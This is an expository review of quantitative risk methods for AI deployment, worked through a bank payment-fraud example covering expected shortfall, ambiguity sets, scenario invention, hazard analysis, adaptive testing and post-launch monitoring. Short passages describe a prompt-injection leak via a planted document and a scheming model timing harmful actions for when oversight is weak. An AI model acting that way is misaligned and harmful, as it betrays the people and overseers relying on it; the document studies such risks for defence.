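At 99%, the limit is 100 times the original probability. In the payment example, fraud has a probability of 0.001, so a distribution in the set can raise it to 0.1. The probability of harmless outcomes then falls to 0.9, which is allowed because the limit restricts only increases. The expected loss under this distribution is 0.1M, equal to the average over the worst 1% of uses.

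ES therefore allows for some of the change in risk that deployment causes. If fraudsters raise p to 0.004 after the launch, the expected loss becomes 0.004M, and a bank that reserved 0.1M per use has more than enough. The 99% ES calculated before the launch is an upper limit on the new expected loss as long as the launch makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely.

It isn't an upper limit on the new ES, which is 0.4M. To get an upper limit, the bank has to combine the two factors. If the launch could make any outcome up to k times as likely, the highest ES it could produce equals the ES of the old distribution with the tail share divided by k. If k is 4, the worst 1% becomes the worst 0.25%, and the old distribution's ES at 99.75% is 0.001M/0.0025 = 0.4M. So a bank that trusts its records and can defend a value of k can get the limit just by raising β.

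A probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by 100, so the guarantee does not cover outcomes that the model treats as impossible. If the bank's records contain no fraud and the analyst sets p to 0, ES is 0 at every level, and the guarantee fails if the launch brings the first fraud. It also fails if a loss of 10M occurs when the model allows only for losses of M.

### Sets around a predicted response

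A bank with a model of how fraudsters will behave can centre its set of possible distributions on the model's prediction. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) starts from a predicted distribution map D(θ) and allows the true map to differ. The set contains every map whose distribution is within a radius ρ of D(θ) at each setting θ. The distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(Q/P) when outcomes come from Q. A setting's robust performative risk is its highest expected loss under any map in the set, and Xue and Sun look for the setting with the lowest robust risk. If the set contains the true map, a setting's true performative risk cannot be higher than its robust risk.

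The table applies this to a bank whose model predicts p = 0.001.

| Radius ρ | Highest p in the set | Worst expected loss | Worst ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001M | 0.1M |
| 0.0025 | 0.004 | 0.004M | 0.4M |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.010M | M |
| 0.37 | 0.100 | 0.100M | M |

The set contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one takes only a search over a single positive number μ:

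worst expected loss = the lowest value, over μ, of μ log E[exp(ℓ/μ)] + μρ.

The expectation uses the predicted distribution, and the exponential gives large losses extra weight. For ρ = 0.0025, the best μ is about 0.72M and the formula gives 0.004M, as in the table.

Xue and Sun use a toy problem to show how robustness changes the choice of a setting θ. The loss is θz, with negative losses counting as gains, and z follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on θ. The robust risk is the predicted risk plus a penalty proportional to the size of θ, so it favours settings closer to zero, where z has less effect on the loss. With a mean of θ + 1, a standard deviation of 1 and ρ = 0.08, the penalty is 0.4 times the size of θ.

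| Setting | Loss if the prediction is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| θ = −0.5, the best if the prediction is right | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| θ = −0.3, the robust choice | −0.21 | −0.09 |

The robust choice gives up 0.04 of the predicted gain and improves the worst case by the same amount.

Xue and Sun also ran credit-scoring simulations in which applicants altered their data to get a better score. The model set the strength of this response at 0.5, but the true strength could be anywhere in a range around that value. The wider the range, the more the robust method could improve on the ordinary one in the worst case. When the radius was too large, the robust method did worse than the ordinary one, and they describe a "sweet spot" of intermediate radii. Their procedure for finding a good radius used the range of true strengths, which they knew because they had chosen it.

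Other researchers repeatedly retrain the system against the worst case in a set of distributions around the latest data, without predicting how the system will change the distribution. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives conditions under which this process converges to a stable system, and *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) has a similar result. As noted earlier about retraining, a stable system can still perform poorly.

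KL sets have the same blind spot as ES. If the predicted distribution has no fraud in it, neither does any distribution in the set, however large the radius. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, avoid this by using Wasserstein distance. Around a record with no fraud, a set with a Wasserstein radius of 0.003M includes the distribution with p = 0.003, for which ES at 99% is 0.3M. Their method replaces each recorded case z with the most damaging case z′ nearby, and charges for the distance:

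robust loss = the highest value, over z′, of ℓ(z′; θ) − λ(θ) × |z − z′|².

A higher λ means a smaller set, and λ can vary with the deployed system. The operator then retrains on the altered cases, and the process converges if people respond weakly enough to each change. In simulations with the credit data that Xue and Sun used, ordinary training predicted more accurately than the Wasserstein and KL versions when applicants did not react to the model, but less accurately than both when they did.

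### Does it matter that the set depends on the decision?

In these methods, the set of possible distributions depends on which system is deployed. Operations researchers had already studied such sets for decisions such as pricing, where a shop's prices affect demand. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2016) presents them as a way to reduce excessive caution, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) works out the mathematics for five common types. A simpler method uses one fixed set for every decision. A bank would do this if it assumed the same range of p for its clerks as for an untried AI system.

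Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026) compared the two approaches on two problems in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*. In the first, a shop sets prices and stock levels for several products before it knows demand. The range of possible demand is the same at every price with the fixed set, but shifts as prices change with the decision-dependent set. The second problem is where to open service centres when customers prefer nearby ones.

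The decision-dependent sets cut costs on new data by up to 11% on average in the pricing problem and 7% in the location problem. They also reduced disappointment, the amount by which actual costs exceed the costs the model predicted, by up to 65%. The gain was larger when prices had a stronger effect on average demand, but it hardly changed with their effect on the spread of demand. The larger problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve with these sets.

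These gains are close to a best case because Rahimian and Mehrotra generated the test data with the same formula for customers' responses that they used in the decision-dependent model. A bank that misjudged how fraudsters respond would gain less and might do worse than with a fixed set. Still, the fixed set made disappointment much larger, and that is the error that matters most to someone setting a reserve.

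### Caution about outcomes and about estimates

A bank that uses ES with a single best estimate of p accounts for the tail but not for its doubts about the estimate. Applying maxmin to expected loss accounts for those doubts but gives the tail no special treatment. Löhr and colleagues combine the two approaches in a rule with separate controls, the level β and a plausibility cut-off c between 0 and 1. The cut-off determines the ambiguity set (they use the older term "credal set"), which contains every distribution that makes the recorded data at least c times as likely as the best-fitting distribution does.

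Suppose the bank has n uses on record and no fraud. The best-fitting value is p = 0, and another value is plausible if (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ c. With c = 0.05, the set of plausible values extends up to about 0.01 after 300 uses, 0.001 after 3,000 and 0.0001 after 30,000. The highest ES at 99% falls from 0.99M to 0.1M and then to 0.01M. More evidence makes the set smaller, but a clean record never brings the highest ES to zero.

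The rule picks the prediction for which

the highest value, over plausible distributions, of E[max(ℓ − v, 0)]

is lowest. Only losses above the threshold v count, and Löhr and colleagues set v with separate data so that about a share 1−β of losses exceed it. Several older rules are special cases.

| Level β | Cut-off c | What the rule minimises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | expected loss under the best estimate |
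| above 0 | 1 | ES under the best estimate |
| 0 | below 1 | worst-case expected loss, as in maxmin |
| close to 1 | below 1 | the worst loss that any plausible distribution allows |
| any | close to 0 | the worst loss among all listed outcomes |

In a small simulated driving task, a short route across three hazardous squares ended in a crash in about 27% of drives but still scored better on average than a safe detour. The drivers had to plan from past records that contained only a few observations of each hazardous square. A driver that minimised ES under its best estimate took the short route whenever the records contained no crash, because it estimated the danger as zero. The driver with the two-part rule never crashed, however few observations it had. Both drivers had the same attitude to risk, so the difference must come from the ambiguity set.

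For image classifiers, Löhr and colleagues build the set for each new image from similar training images. When they degraded images of blood cells, their sets grew as accuracy fell, while the sets from rival methods barely changed. On tissue images, ES was no higher than with the alternatives at every level of damage, and the average loss rose only slightly on images with little damage.

Nothing in these experiments reacted to the system, though. A set that grows when a case looks unfamiliar is a good defence against blurred images, but a weaker one against fraudsters who make their payments look like ones the bank has approved thousands of times. The bank's records contain plenty of similar payments, so the set is small when it should be large.

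### Harm that money cannot offset

So far the loss has been a sum of money, but an AI agent can lose money, leak data and break rules in a single session. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) measures the risk of such a system by the set of all combinations of safeguards that would make the remaining harm acceptable. Harm is acceptable if the ES of each kind of harm is below its own limit and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe is below a separate limit. A riskier system has a smaller set, and an empty set means that no available combination is enough.

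The four coherence axioms fare differently.

| Property | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Yes | More harm leaves fewer acceptable combinations |
| Translation invariance | No | No fixed amount of protection cancels a fixed amount of harm |
| Positive homogeneity | No | Twice as many uses can overwhelm human reviewers and more than double the risk |
| Subadditivity | Only for the ES of each kind of harm | The measure as a whole keeps a weaker property, convexity |

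Nagaraj and Lee say that subadditivity formally holds, but the whole measure can't be subadditive if risk can more than double when use doubles. Convexity does allow risk to grow faster than use, because it requires only that the risk of a weighted average of two positions be no greater than the same weighted average of their risks.

Translation invariance is the axiom that lets a bank offset risk with cash, and Nagaraj and Lee give several reasons why it fails. There is no agreed exchange rate between a dollar, a leaked customer record and a breach of the rules. Cash also works as a buffer because a later payment can make up for an earlier financial loss, but some losses aren't financial. A bank can use its reserve to repay a customer after a fraud, but not to make leaked records secret again. This argument is strongest for harm that nobody can compensate. Courts award money for leaked data,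 so cash offsets part of the damage for many harms.

Attackers enter through the ambiguity set. Nagaraj and Lee define the worst case as

the highest value, over possible attacks Q, of E_Q[harm] − cost(Q).

Finance uses a formula of the same form, in which the second term is a penalty for implausible scenarios. Here the second term is the attacker's cost. Suppose one attack raises p to 0.004 and costs fraudsters 0.001M per payment, while another raises p to 0.010 and costs 0.009M. Subtracting the cost from pM gives 0.003M for the first attack and 0.001M for the second, so the cheaper attack is the one to plan for.

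The formula helps identify the likely attack but is poorly suited to sizing a reserve, because the bank would lose 0.004M per payment however much the fraudsters spent. It also assumes that attackers value the bank's losses at the same rate as the bank does, which is roughly right for thieves but wrong for saboteurs. Nagaraj and Lee instead include every attack that costs no more than a budget δ. The worst expected loss is 0.004M with a budget of 0.001M and 0.010M with a budget of 0.009M.

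The simulation covers 500,000 customer sessions of 12 steps each, 3% of them under attack. An attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% at each step, which raises the chance of at least one in a session from about 5% to 91%. It also makes losses larger and harder to recover. Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach of harm gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775 because the three rise together. At the 99% level, value at risk is about $17,000 and expected shortfall about $166,000. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% are under attack.

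Nagaraj and Lee then held the safeguards fixed and varied the attack. When they moderately increased every aspect of the attack at once, each kind of harm rose to between 1.5 and 2.3 times its limit. An analyst who builds an ambiguity set by varying one number at a time would leave out such combinations.

Nagaraj and Lee also compared groups of 256 agents. An agent on its own needed $2,245 of capital. In a group, each agent needed $153 if the agents failed independently and $782 if they shared a model. The shared-model group therefore needed about two thirds less capital per agent than a lone agent, although Nagaraj and Lee describe it as gaining essentially nothing from diversification. All the inputs are invented, so the simulation shows how these effects can arise but gives little evidence of their size in a real bank.

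### How large should the set be?

The data only partly determine the size of the set. Records limit how far p can plausibly be from its past value, as in Löhr and colleagues' rule, but someone still has to choose the cut-off. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) learns both the centre and the radius from data for each situation. However, records from before the launch contain nothing about fraudsters' response to it, so the part of the radius that allows for their response has to be based on something else.

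Xue and Sun suggest listing the responses one wants protection against and choosing the smallest radius that covers them. If a small sample from actual use is available, they choose the radius that performs best on it. Another option is an attack budget, which is easier to discuss with a security team than a KL radius. All of these methods are better than picking an arbitrary number because people can debate the choice, but they still require judgment.

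A bank with enough data from actual use might not need a set of distributions. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, used 12,000 held-out records to keep the ES of the worst 20% of cases below a target when steering radio beams. Their method met the target in all 500 trials, while a rule based on VaR, which was not designed to control ES, missed it in 53.4%. The guarantee holds only if the records come from the distribution the system will face, and it weakens quickly for rarer losses. At the 99% level, their formula's safety margin with 12,000 records would be about 1.6M, more than the largest possible loss.

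The opposite complaint is that if the set is large enough to be safe, every option would be rejected. In the table for Xue and Sun's method, ES at 99% reaches its maximum at a radius of only 0.014. If the bank's sets for the clerks and the AI system both include p = 0.01, both options have a worst-case ES of M, and the bank can't use the measure to choose between them.

Often the problem is the set's shape, not its size. Suppose that after the launch all of the bank's customers might come from a group that makes up 20% of them today. For this case Xue and Sun suggest a radius of −log 0.2, or 1.61, though they say it could be too cautious. In the payment example, that radius lets p rise to about 0.32. But if p is 0.001 among all customers, it can't exceed 0.005 in a group that makes up a fifth of them. A set that limits how much likelier each outcome can become gives the same limit, since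 ES at 80% is 0.005M. The KL set is 64 times more pessimistic because it includes distributions that this change in customers could never produce.

Decision-dependent sets also help, because the bank can use a narrow range for clerks it has watched for years and a wide one for the new system. Sometimes the bank can work out how large the set must be before the decision changes, instead of choosing a size. With a predicted p of 0.001 for the AI system and a worst case of 0.0025 for the clerks, a bank following the maxmin rule chooses the system unless fraudsters could make fraud more than 2.5 times as likely as predicted. The managers then only have to judge whether a rise that large is credible.

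A set that is too small is more dangerous, because the guarantee fails if the true distribution lies outside it, and the calculation can't reveal that this has happened. By the Wasserstein bound given earlier, if the true distribution is a distance d from the nearest member of the set, ES can exceed the set's worst case by at most d/(1−β). If the set stops at p = 0.004 and the true value is 0.005, the bank underestimates ES at 99% by 0.1M, which a moderate extra reserve would cover. But if fraud tips, as in the threshold example, p jumps from 0.0011 to 0.011. The same set then gives a worst-case expected loss of 0.004M instead of the true 0.011M, and a worst-case ES of 0.4M instead of the true M.

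## What if the harmful outcomes cannot be listed in advance?

An ambiguity set allows for doubt about how likely each outcome is, but someone has to list the outcomes first. The payment example lists two outcomes, no harm and one fraudulent approval. Widening the range for p does not add a third, such as criminals emptying accounts in one weekend at forty banks that all bought the same model.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that gaps in the list of harmful outcomes are the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A regulator who suspects that a new drug harms the liver knows what liver damage looks like and roughly what it costs, and only has to estimate how likely it is. With frontier AI, regulators also have to identify some of the harmful events themselves. The paper sorts catastrophes into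 those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. It proposes to shrink the last group by inventing disaster scenarios, which insurance specialists would then quantify.

### Inventing disasters and pricing them

In 2024, a US government programme for terrorism insurance asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The request specified the amount of explosive, the wind and the contaminated area, so an insurer could check which of its customers were in that area.

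Carpenter and colleagues propose routinely doing the same for AI. One team writes a detailed account of a disaster as a chain of events. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance risks, estimates how often such a disaster would happen and how much it would cost. The first team adds the result to a running total, publishes it and writes the next account. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 New York subway passengers to it.

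The Atlanta precedent supports only half of this plan. The request covered only losses, which insurers can work out from addresses and policies. It did not cover the likelihood of the attack, which is much harder to estimate.

Carpenter and colleagues add up the results using a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Events of each kind happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes an average loss of ξ. The expected annual loss from that kind of event is λ × ξ, and the total is the sum over all kinds. The table gives invented figures for the bank.

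| Kind of event | Source | Average rate | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of fraud | records | 2 a year | $1 million | $2 million |
| Criminals exploit a flaw that many banks share | imagined | once in 50 years | $200 million | $4 million |
| Insider corrupts the training data | imagined | once in 100 years | $100 million | $1 million |

An analyst who used only the bank's records would report $2 million a year instead of $7 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the chance, π, that such an analyst would have thought of an imagined event anyway. On average, the estimate then falls short by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each kind of imagined event. If π is 0.25 for both kinds, the average shortfall is 0.75 × $5 million, or $3.75 million a year.

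Omitting events distorts tail measures far more than expected loss. If every event costs exactly its average, expected shortfall (ES) at 99% for the bank's annual loss is about $6.6 million based on the records alone and $209 million with the imagined events included. Adding those events multiplies expected loss by 3.5 and ES by more than 30. The longer list may still be incomplete. If a $2 billion disaster that nobody has imagined happens once in 200 years, the true expected loss is $17 million a year and the true ES is about $1.1 billion.

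### When a longer list makes the estimate worse

Carpenter and colleagues go too far in claiming that even biased speculation is better than none, as long as it produces new scenarios. Leaving out an event that really costs $4 million a year makes the total $4 million too low, but including it at $10 million makes the total $6 million too high. If the rest of the total is right, adding a scenario reduces the error only when its estimated cost is less than twice its true cost, which is a hard standard to meet for events that have never happened.

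Carpenter and colleagues' model avoids the problem by assuming that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Elsewhere they discuss exaggerated fears, which are one reason for keeping the writers and the underwriters apart. It is sensible to let a sceptical underwriter give a vivid but far-fetched story a tiny probability, but underwriters have no claims records for AI catastrophes to guide them. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who speculate may become overconfident that they have missed little, while a more naive analyst might leave a large margin for what they have missed.

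Detail causes another difficulty, because underwriters need it to estimate a loss, but every added detail makes the story less likely. Suppose a radioactive bomb goes off somewhere in the country once in 100 years, is equally likely at each of 1,000 street corners and costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the underwriters price only the story about one corner, they add $10,000 a year to the total. If they price all such bombs instead, a later story about a different corner counts the same risk twice. The underwriters therefore have to agree which class of events each story represents, and the classes must not overlap.

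Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many harmful scenarios both have missed. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, there are about 100 in total, and about 30 are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. But teams with similar training tend to think of the same scenarios, which makes the estimate too low. The missing scenarios may also include the worst ones.

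### Fixed rates and changing behaviour

A scenario can include people's reactions to an AI system, but λ, the rate of fraud in the model, is fixed once the underwriters have priced the scenario. If the bank later lets its system approve more payments, λ stays the same until someone estimates it again.

The model also assumes that one event does not make the next more likely. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks often come in clusters after someone finds a weakness. Suppose each wave of fraud inspires half a further wave on average. Each original wave leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 waves in total, including itself, and the expected loss doubles. If each wave inspires an average of 0.9 further waves, the total is 10. If the average is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, much as in the threshold models of riots.

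Carpenter and colleagues suggest that an AI system with harmful goals might also react to the list itself by favouring actions that people have not imagined and are not prepared to detect, so some scenarios should stay private. This conflicts with publishing every round. They also suggest that a constant rate may suit a scheming model, because such a model would avoid giving away when it will act. But a model that responds to what people can detect would more plausibly wait until oversight was weak, so the rate would depend on the oversight.

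The stories can be useful even if nobody believes the numbers. In the subway example, the company could watch for suspicious chemistry requests and alert security agencies, which could then check laboratories for the materials. An analyst needs a plausible chain of events to find a step where someone could stop the attack, but doesn't need to know λ.

### A systematic search for hazards

A writing team may still overlook whole areas of risk. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a more orderly search, based on a nuclear industry method that terrorism analysts also borrowed. Because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, as a nuclear plant's pumps and valves do, assessors work through a classification of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access that let it act, and the parts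 of society and nature that it could harm.

The assessors imagine each entry at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from success, such as an AI system carrying out a dangerous plan well, and harm from failure, such as a system misunderstanding a safety rule. They also consider combinations, since strong reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access are more dangerous together than separately.

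The assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. Suppose a company's AI assistant reads documents from outside the company, and an attacker plants one with hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question and sends confidential data to the attacker. The assessors can work forwards from the assistant's access to documents, or backwards from the leak by asking what must have gone wrong. Doing both makes them more likely to notice a missing step.

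To estimate the likelihood of a pathway, they multiply the probabilities of its steps. In a simple case,

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Multiplying illustrative values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1 gives 0.0005. Tests can inform the estimates for individual steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to defeat it.

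Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers odds below one in a trillion. The bands avoid false precision, but uncertainty grows as assessors multiply probabilities along the chain. If they can only place each of three probabilities within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. For example, if each probability is equally likely to be anywhere in its tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, 95% of the products lie within a range of about 90-fold.

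### The worst scenario or the sum of them all

Each scenario also gets one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report shows the highest level for each part of the classification and the highest overall. Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest levels because in an average, minor scenarios would make serious ones count for less.

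That is a good reason to avoid averaging the risks, but they can still be added. Suppose ten independent pathways each have a 5% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one causes it is about 40%, yet the highest risk level is the same as for a single pathway. The report has a separate table that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could still notice all ten.

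Leaving out a scenario always makes a sum too low, but it makes the maximum too low only if that scenario is worse than everything on the list. The method also has an upward bias, because it keeps the highest well-justified estimate when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, and a larger team is more likely to include someone with a very high estimate. The upward bias and the effect of missing scenarios may partly cancel, but there is no evidence on how often they do.

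The framework represents responses better than a plain list of failures. Assessors can add what Wisakanto and colleagues call propagation operators, which describe how harm spreads and grows. In their hospital example, a biased diagnostic system does more damage as other hospitals adopt similar models and doctors adapt their practice to it. But most estimates of these effects depend on expert judgment, and assessors record each effect as another step in a chain. The chain does not show how the doctors would react if the hospital changed the system.

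At publication, the accompanying workbook was an early version in its first user tests. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may not get exactly the same results, and that the workbook's examples may narrow what assessors think of. They defend breadth by preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable for deciding what to investigate next, but a regulator checking a system against a numerical limit needs more precision.

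### Causal models

Analysts who study each causal chain separately can miss that one weakness contributes to several disasters. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend building scenarios and estimating their probabilities within the same causal model. A fault tree starts with a harm and works back to combinations of causes that would be enough to produce it. An event tree starts with an event and branches on whether each safeguard works. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with probabilities for each effect given its causes.

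Suppose 1% of the payments sent to the bank are fraudulent. The AI system approves 40% of the frauds that skilled criminals attempt and 2.5% of other frauds. The network has an arrow from the launch to the share of frauds that skilled criminals attempt, and another from that share to p, the probability of a fraudulent approval.

| | Frauds by skilled criminals | Frauds approved | p | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
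| Before they react to the launch | 20% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.1M |
| After they react | 80% | 32.5% | 0.00325 | 0.325M |

The system's performance against each group stays the same, and only the mix of criminals changes. If skilled criminals also steal customer data, the analyst can draw an arrow to that harm too, so that both risks rise together. Like a list, the network would leave out the response to the launch if nobody had drawn the first arrow and estimated its effect.

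Touzet and colleagues give another example of a response that simple models miss. Email scammers learn from their failures, but a model might treat every attempt as independent. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 failures, the chance of at least one success is 96%.

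Feedback is harder to show in a Bayesian network because the network cannot contain a loop. An analyst who wants to show a spiral of forced sales has to draw each round separately. System-theoretic process analysis, another method in Touzet and colleagues' review, describes a system as loops of control and feedback. It is good at finding dangerous interactions, such as a monitor approving a disguised request while the human who could overrule it is slow to act, but it does not estimate how likely these hazards are.

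Several AI companies have turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues object that people writing a safety case look for evidence to support that claim, and so may never explore other ways the system could fail. A risk model can supply evidence for a safety case, but a persuasive safety case doesn't show that the list of scenarios is complete.

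### Borrowing losses from similar events

A causal model still needs a distribution of losses for each harm. When there are no records, Perrier suggests using "lookalike distributions" from other fields. For example, a bank might use losses from past computer break-ins to represent losses from failures of its AI system. According to Touzet and colleagues, Perrier combines these distributions with models of how the stages of a process are linked. Some of the links are copulas, functions that join separate distributions and can model the tendency of large losses to occur together.

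The choice of lookalike matters most in the tail. Suppose the bank considers two sources in which every loss is at least $1 million. The probability of a loss above y million dollars is 1/y² in the first source and 1/y^1.25 in the second, so large losses are more common in the second.

| Borrowed distribution | Average loss | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/y² | $2 million | $20 million |
| 1/y^1.25 | $5 million | $199 million |

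The averages differ by a factor of 2.5, but the ES figures differ by a factor of ten. To choose between the sources, the bank has to judge how similar the events are, and it can't check that judgment against its own losses until it has some.

A borrowed distribution of losses can include people's responses if the bank chooses it well. For example, losses from the years after banks introduced online payments would reflect how criminals reacted to that change, unlike losses from a period when nothing changed. But those criminals were reacting to a different technology, and borrowing a distribution does not add kinds of harm that are missing from the scenarios.

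### Asking experts

When there is no suitable lookalike, analysts ask experts. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Murray that used a structured procedure to question cybersecurity experts. The experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete one step of a cyberattack. These estimates link a model's test score to the probability of a real event.

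This question is better than asking how dangerous the model is, because it is about what happens when attackers have the model. But the answer does not show how many more people would attempt an attack or how quickly defenders would adapt.

Experts often disagree widely about rare events, and how an analyst combines their estimates can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose five experts estimate the annual probability of a $200 million loss as 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

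| Rule for combining the answers | Probability | Expected loss per year | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | $0.2 million | $20 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.25% | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| Average | 2.2% | $4.5 million | $200 million |
| Highest | 10% | $20 million | $200 million |

The expected loss varies by a factor of 100, although the evidence is the same in every row. The average depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, while the median would not change if that expert's answer fell from 10% to 1%. Anyone who publishes a combined figure should therefore also publish the individual answers and the reasons behind them. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to judge probabilities and using varied panels to reduce individual biases, but neither helps much if all the experts overlook the same scenario.

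Role-play lets experts discover steps as they go. Carpenter and colleagues cite an exercise that Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran for the research organisation RAND and published in 2024. Teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would have found a deadlier method later. AI models have also become far more capable since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

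### Tests in which the environment adapts

Trivedi and colleagues propose dynamic evaluation, which tests AI systems against other actors that change their behaviour. They describe any evaluation as a distribution of test situations and a rule for scoring the system. In a static evaluation, the distribution is the same for every system tested, while in a dynamic evaluation it depends on the system, because simulated people, firms or programs respond to what the system does. Adding scenarios to a static test broadens it but does not make it dynamic.

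Suppose fraudsters use ten kinds of fraud equally often, and the bank can choose between two filters. Filter A approves 10% of each kind. Filter B approves 2% of nine kinds and 40% of the tenth.

| Filter | Frauds approved in a static test | Frauds approved once every fraudster uses the easiest kind |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 5.8% | 40% |

The static test favours filter B, however many past frauds the bank includes. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, p for filter B is 0.00058 in the test but rises to 0.004 after the fraudsters adapt. For filter A, p is 0.001 both before and after they adapt.

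Replacing filter A with filter B at first reduces the share of approved frauds by 4.2 percentage points, but the fraudsters' response then raises it by 34.2 points. Filter B becomes the worse choice once about one fraudster in eight has switched to the tenth kind, so the bank doesn't need a precise forecast of how fraudsters will respond.

In a useful dynamic evaluation, the simulated fraudsters must adapt in order to gain something. The tester has to decide how they learn and check this against how real fraudsters behave. The tester also has to decide how many rounds to simulate in which the bank and the fraudsters anticipate each other.

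The score also depends on how the simulated population ends up behaving. Trivedi and colleagues want testers to specify which kind of equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, a score describes. Under some rules of adaptation, the time a population takes to reach its most robust equilibrium grows exponentially with the population's size, so a short simulation may show only a temporary state. To make the scores comparable, the bank should test both filters against the same populations, then repeat the test with several other populations.

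Trivedi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no existing approach met all these requirements. Tests of dangerous capabilities sometimes include other actors, but those actors usually follow a script. Simulated markets and societies let whole populations interact, which is closer to what is needed, but their results are only as realistic as the simulated participants.

The choice of those participants can reverse the conclusion. In the simulated investment fund described earlier, an analyst could have concluded that a run on a sound fund was certain or impossible, depending on whether the simulated investors learned by trial and error or were language models.

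One way to check a simulator is to test whether it reproduces a response that someone has already measured. For example, a simulator of the small German petrol markets fails if it shows margins rising as soon as one station adopts pricing software. Passing would be good evidence that the simulator is accurate for similar markets, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how people would behave in an unprecedented catastrophe.

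Leaving an actor out of a simulation can bias the result in either direction. The estimated risk is too low if attackers are missing, but it may be too high if the simulation omits customers who report suspicious payments or banks that warn each other. This differs from leaving a loss out of a sum, which always makes the total too low. A cautious analyst therefore needs to consider which actors are missing before adding a margin for them.

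Dynamic evaluation can also produce outcomes that nobody listed. A simulation of restaurants and booking assistants might reveal phantom bookings even if its designers had never thought of them. But it can produce only outcomes that its rules allow. If the simulated restaurants can't charge a cancellation fee, the simulation will never show customers paying one.

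## How can a risk estimate be kept current after deployment?

Simulated fraudsters can do only what their designer allowed for, but once the payment system is running, the bank can watch real ones. Its new records show how people respond to the system, including in ways nobody listed. The bank can use these records to correct its estimate of p, the probability of a fraudulent approval, but it has to distinguish a real change in p from chance variation before the losses grow too large.

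### Checking as often as one likes

Suppose the bank tests each month's records separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Even if nothing changes, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could divide the 5% among the tests, but it would have to know in advance how many there will be. If the tests also share data, dividing the 5% makes the monitor slower to detect a real change than it needs to be.

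Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this with a margin of error that holds at every moment at once. Their monitor raises an alarm when

lower limit on the average loss since launch > upper limit on the average loss before launch + tolerance.

If the true average since launch never exceeds the old one by more than the tolerance, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the bank chooses. The monitor ignores changes that do no harm, such as customers buying different things.

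The bank has to investigate some payments to learn their true outcomes, which is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second model to classify the cases nobody has investigated, and uses the investigated ones to correct for that model's errors. Suppose the second model classifies 0.4% of 10,000 uninvestigated payments as fraudulent approvals. Among 2,000 investigated payments, it classifies 0.2% as fraudulent approvals, but the true share is 0.3%. The corrected estimate is 0.4% + 0.3% − 0.2% = 0.5%. This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, and a good second model makes it more precise.

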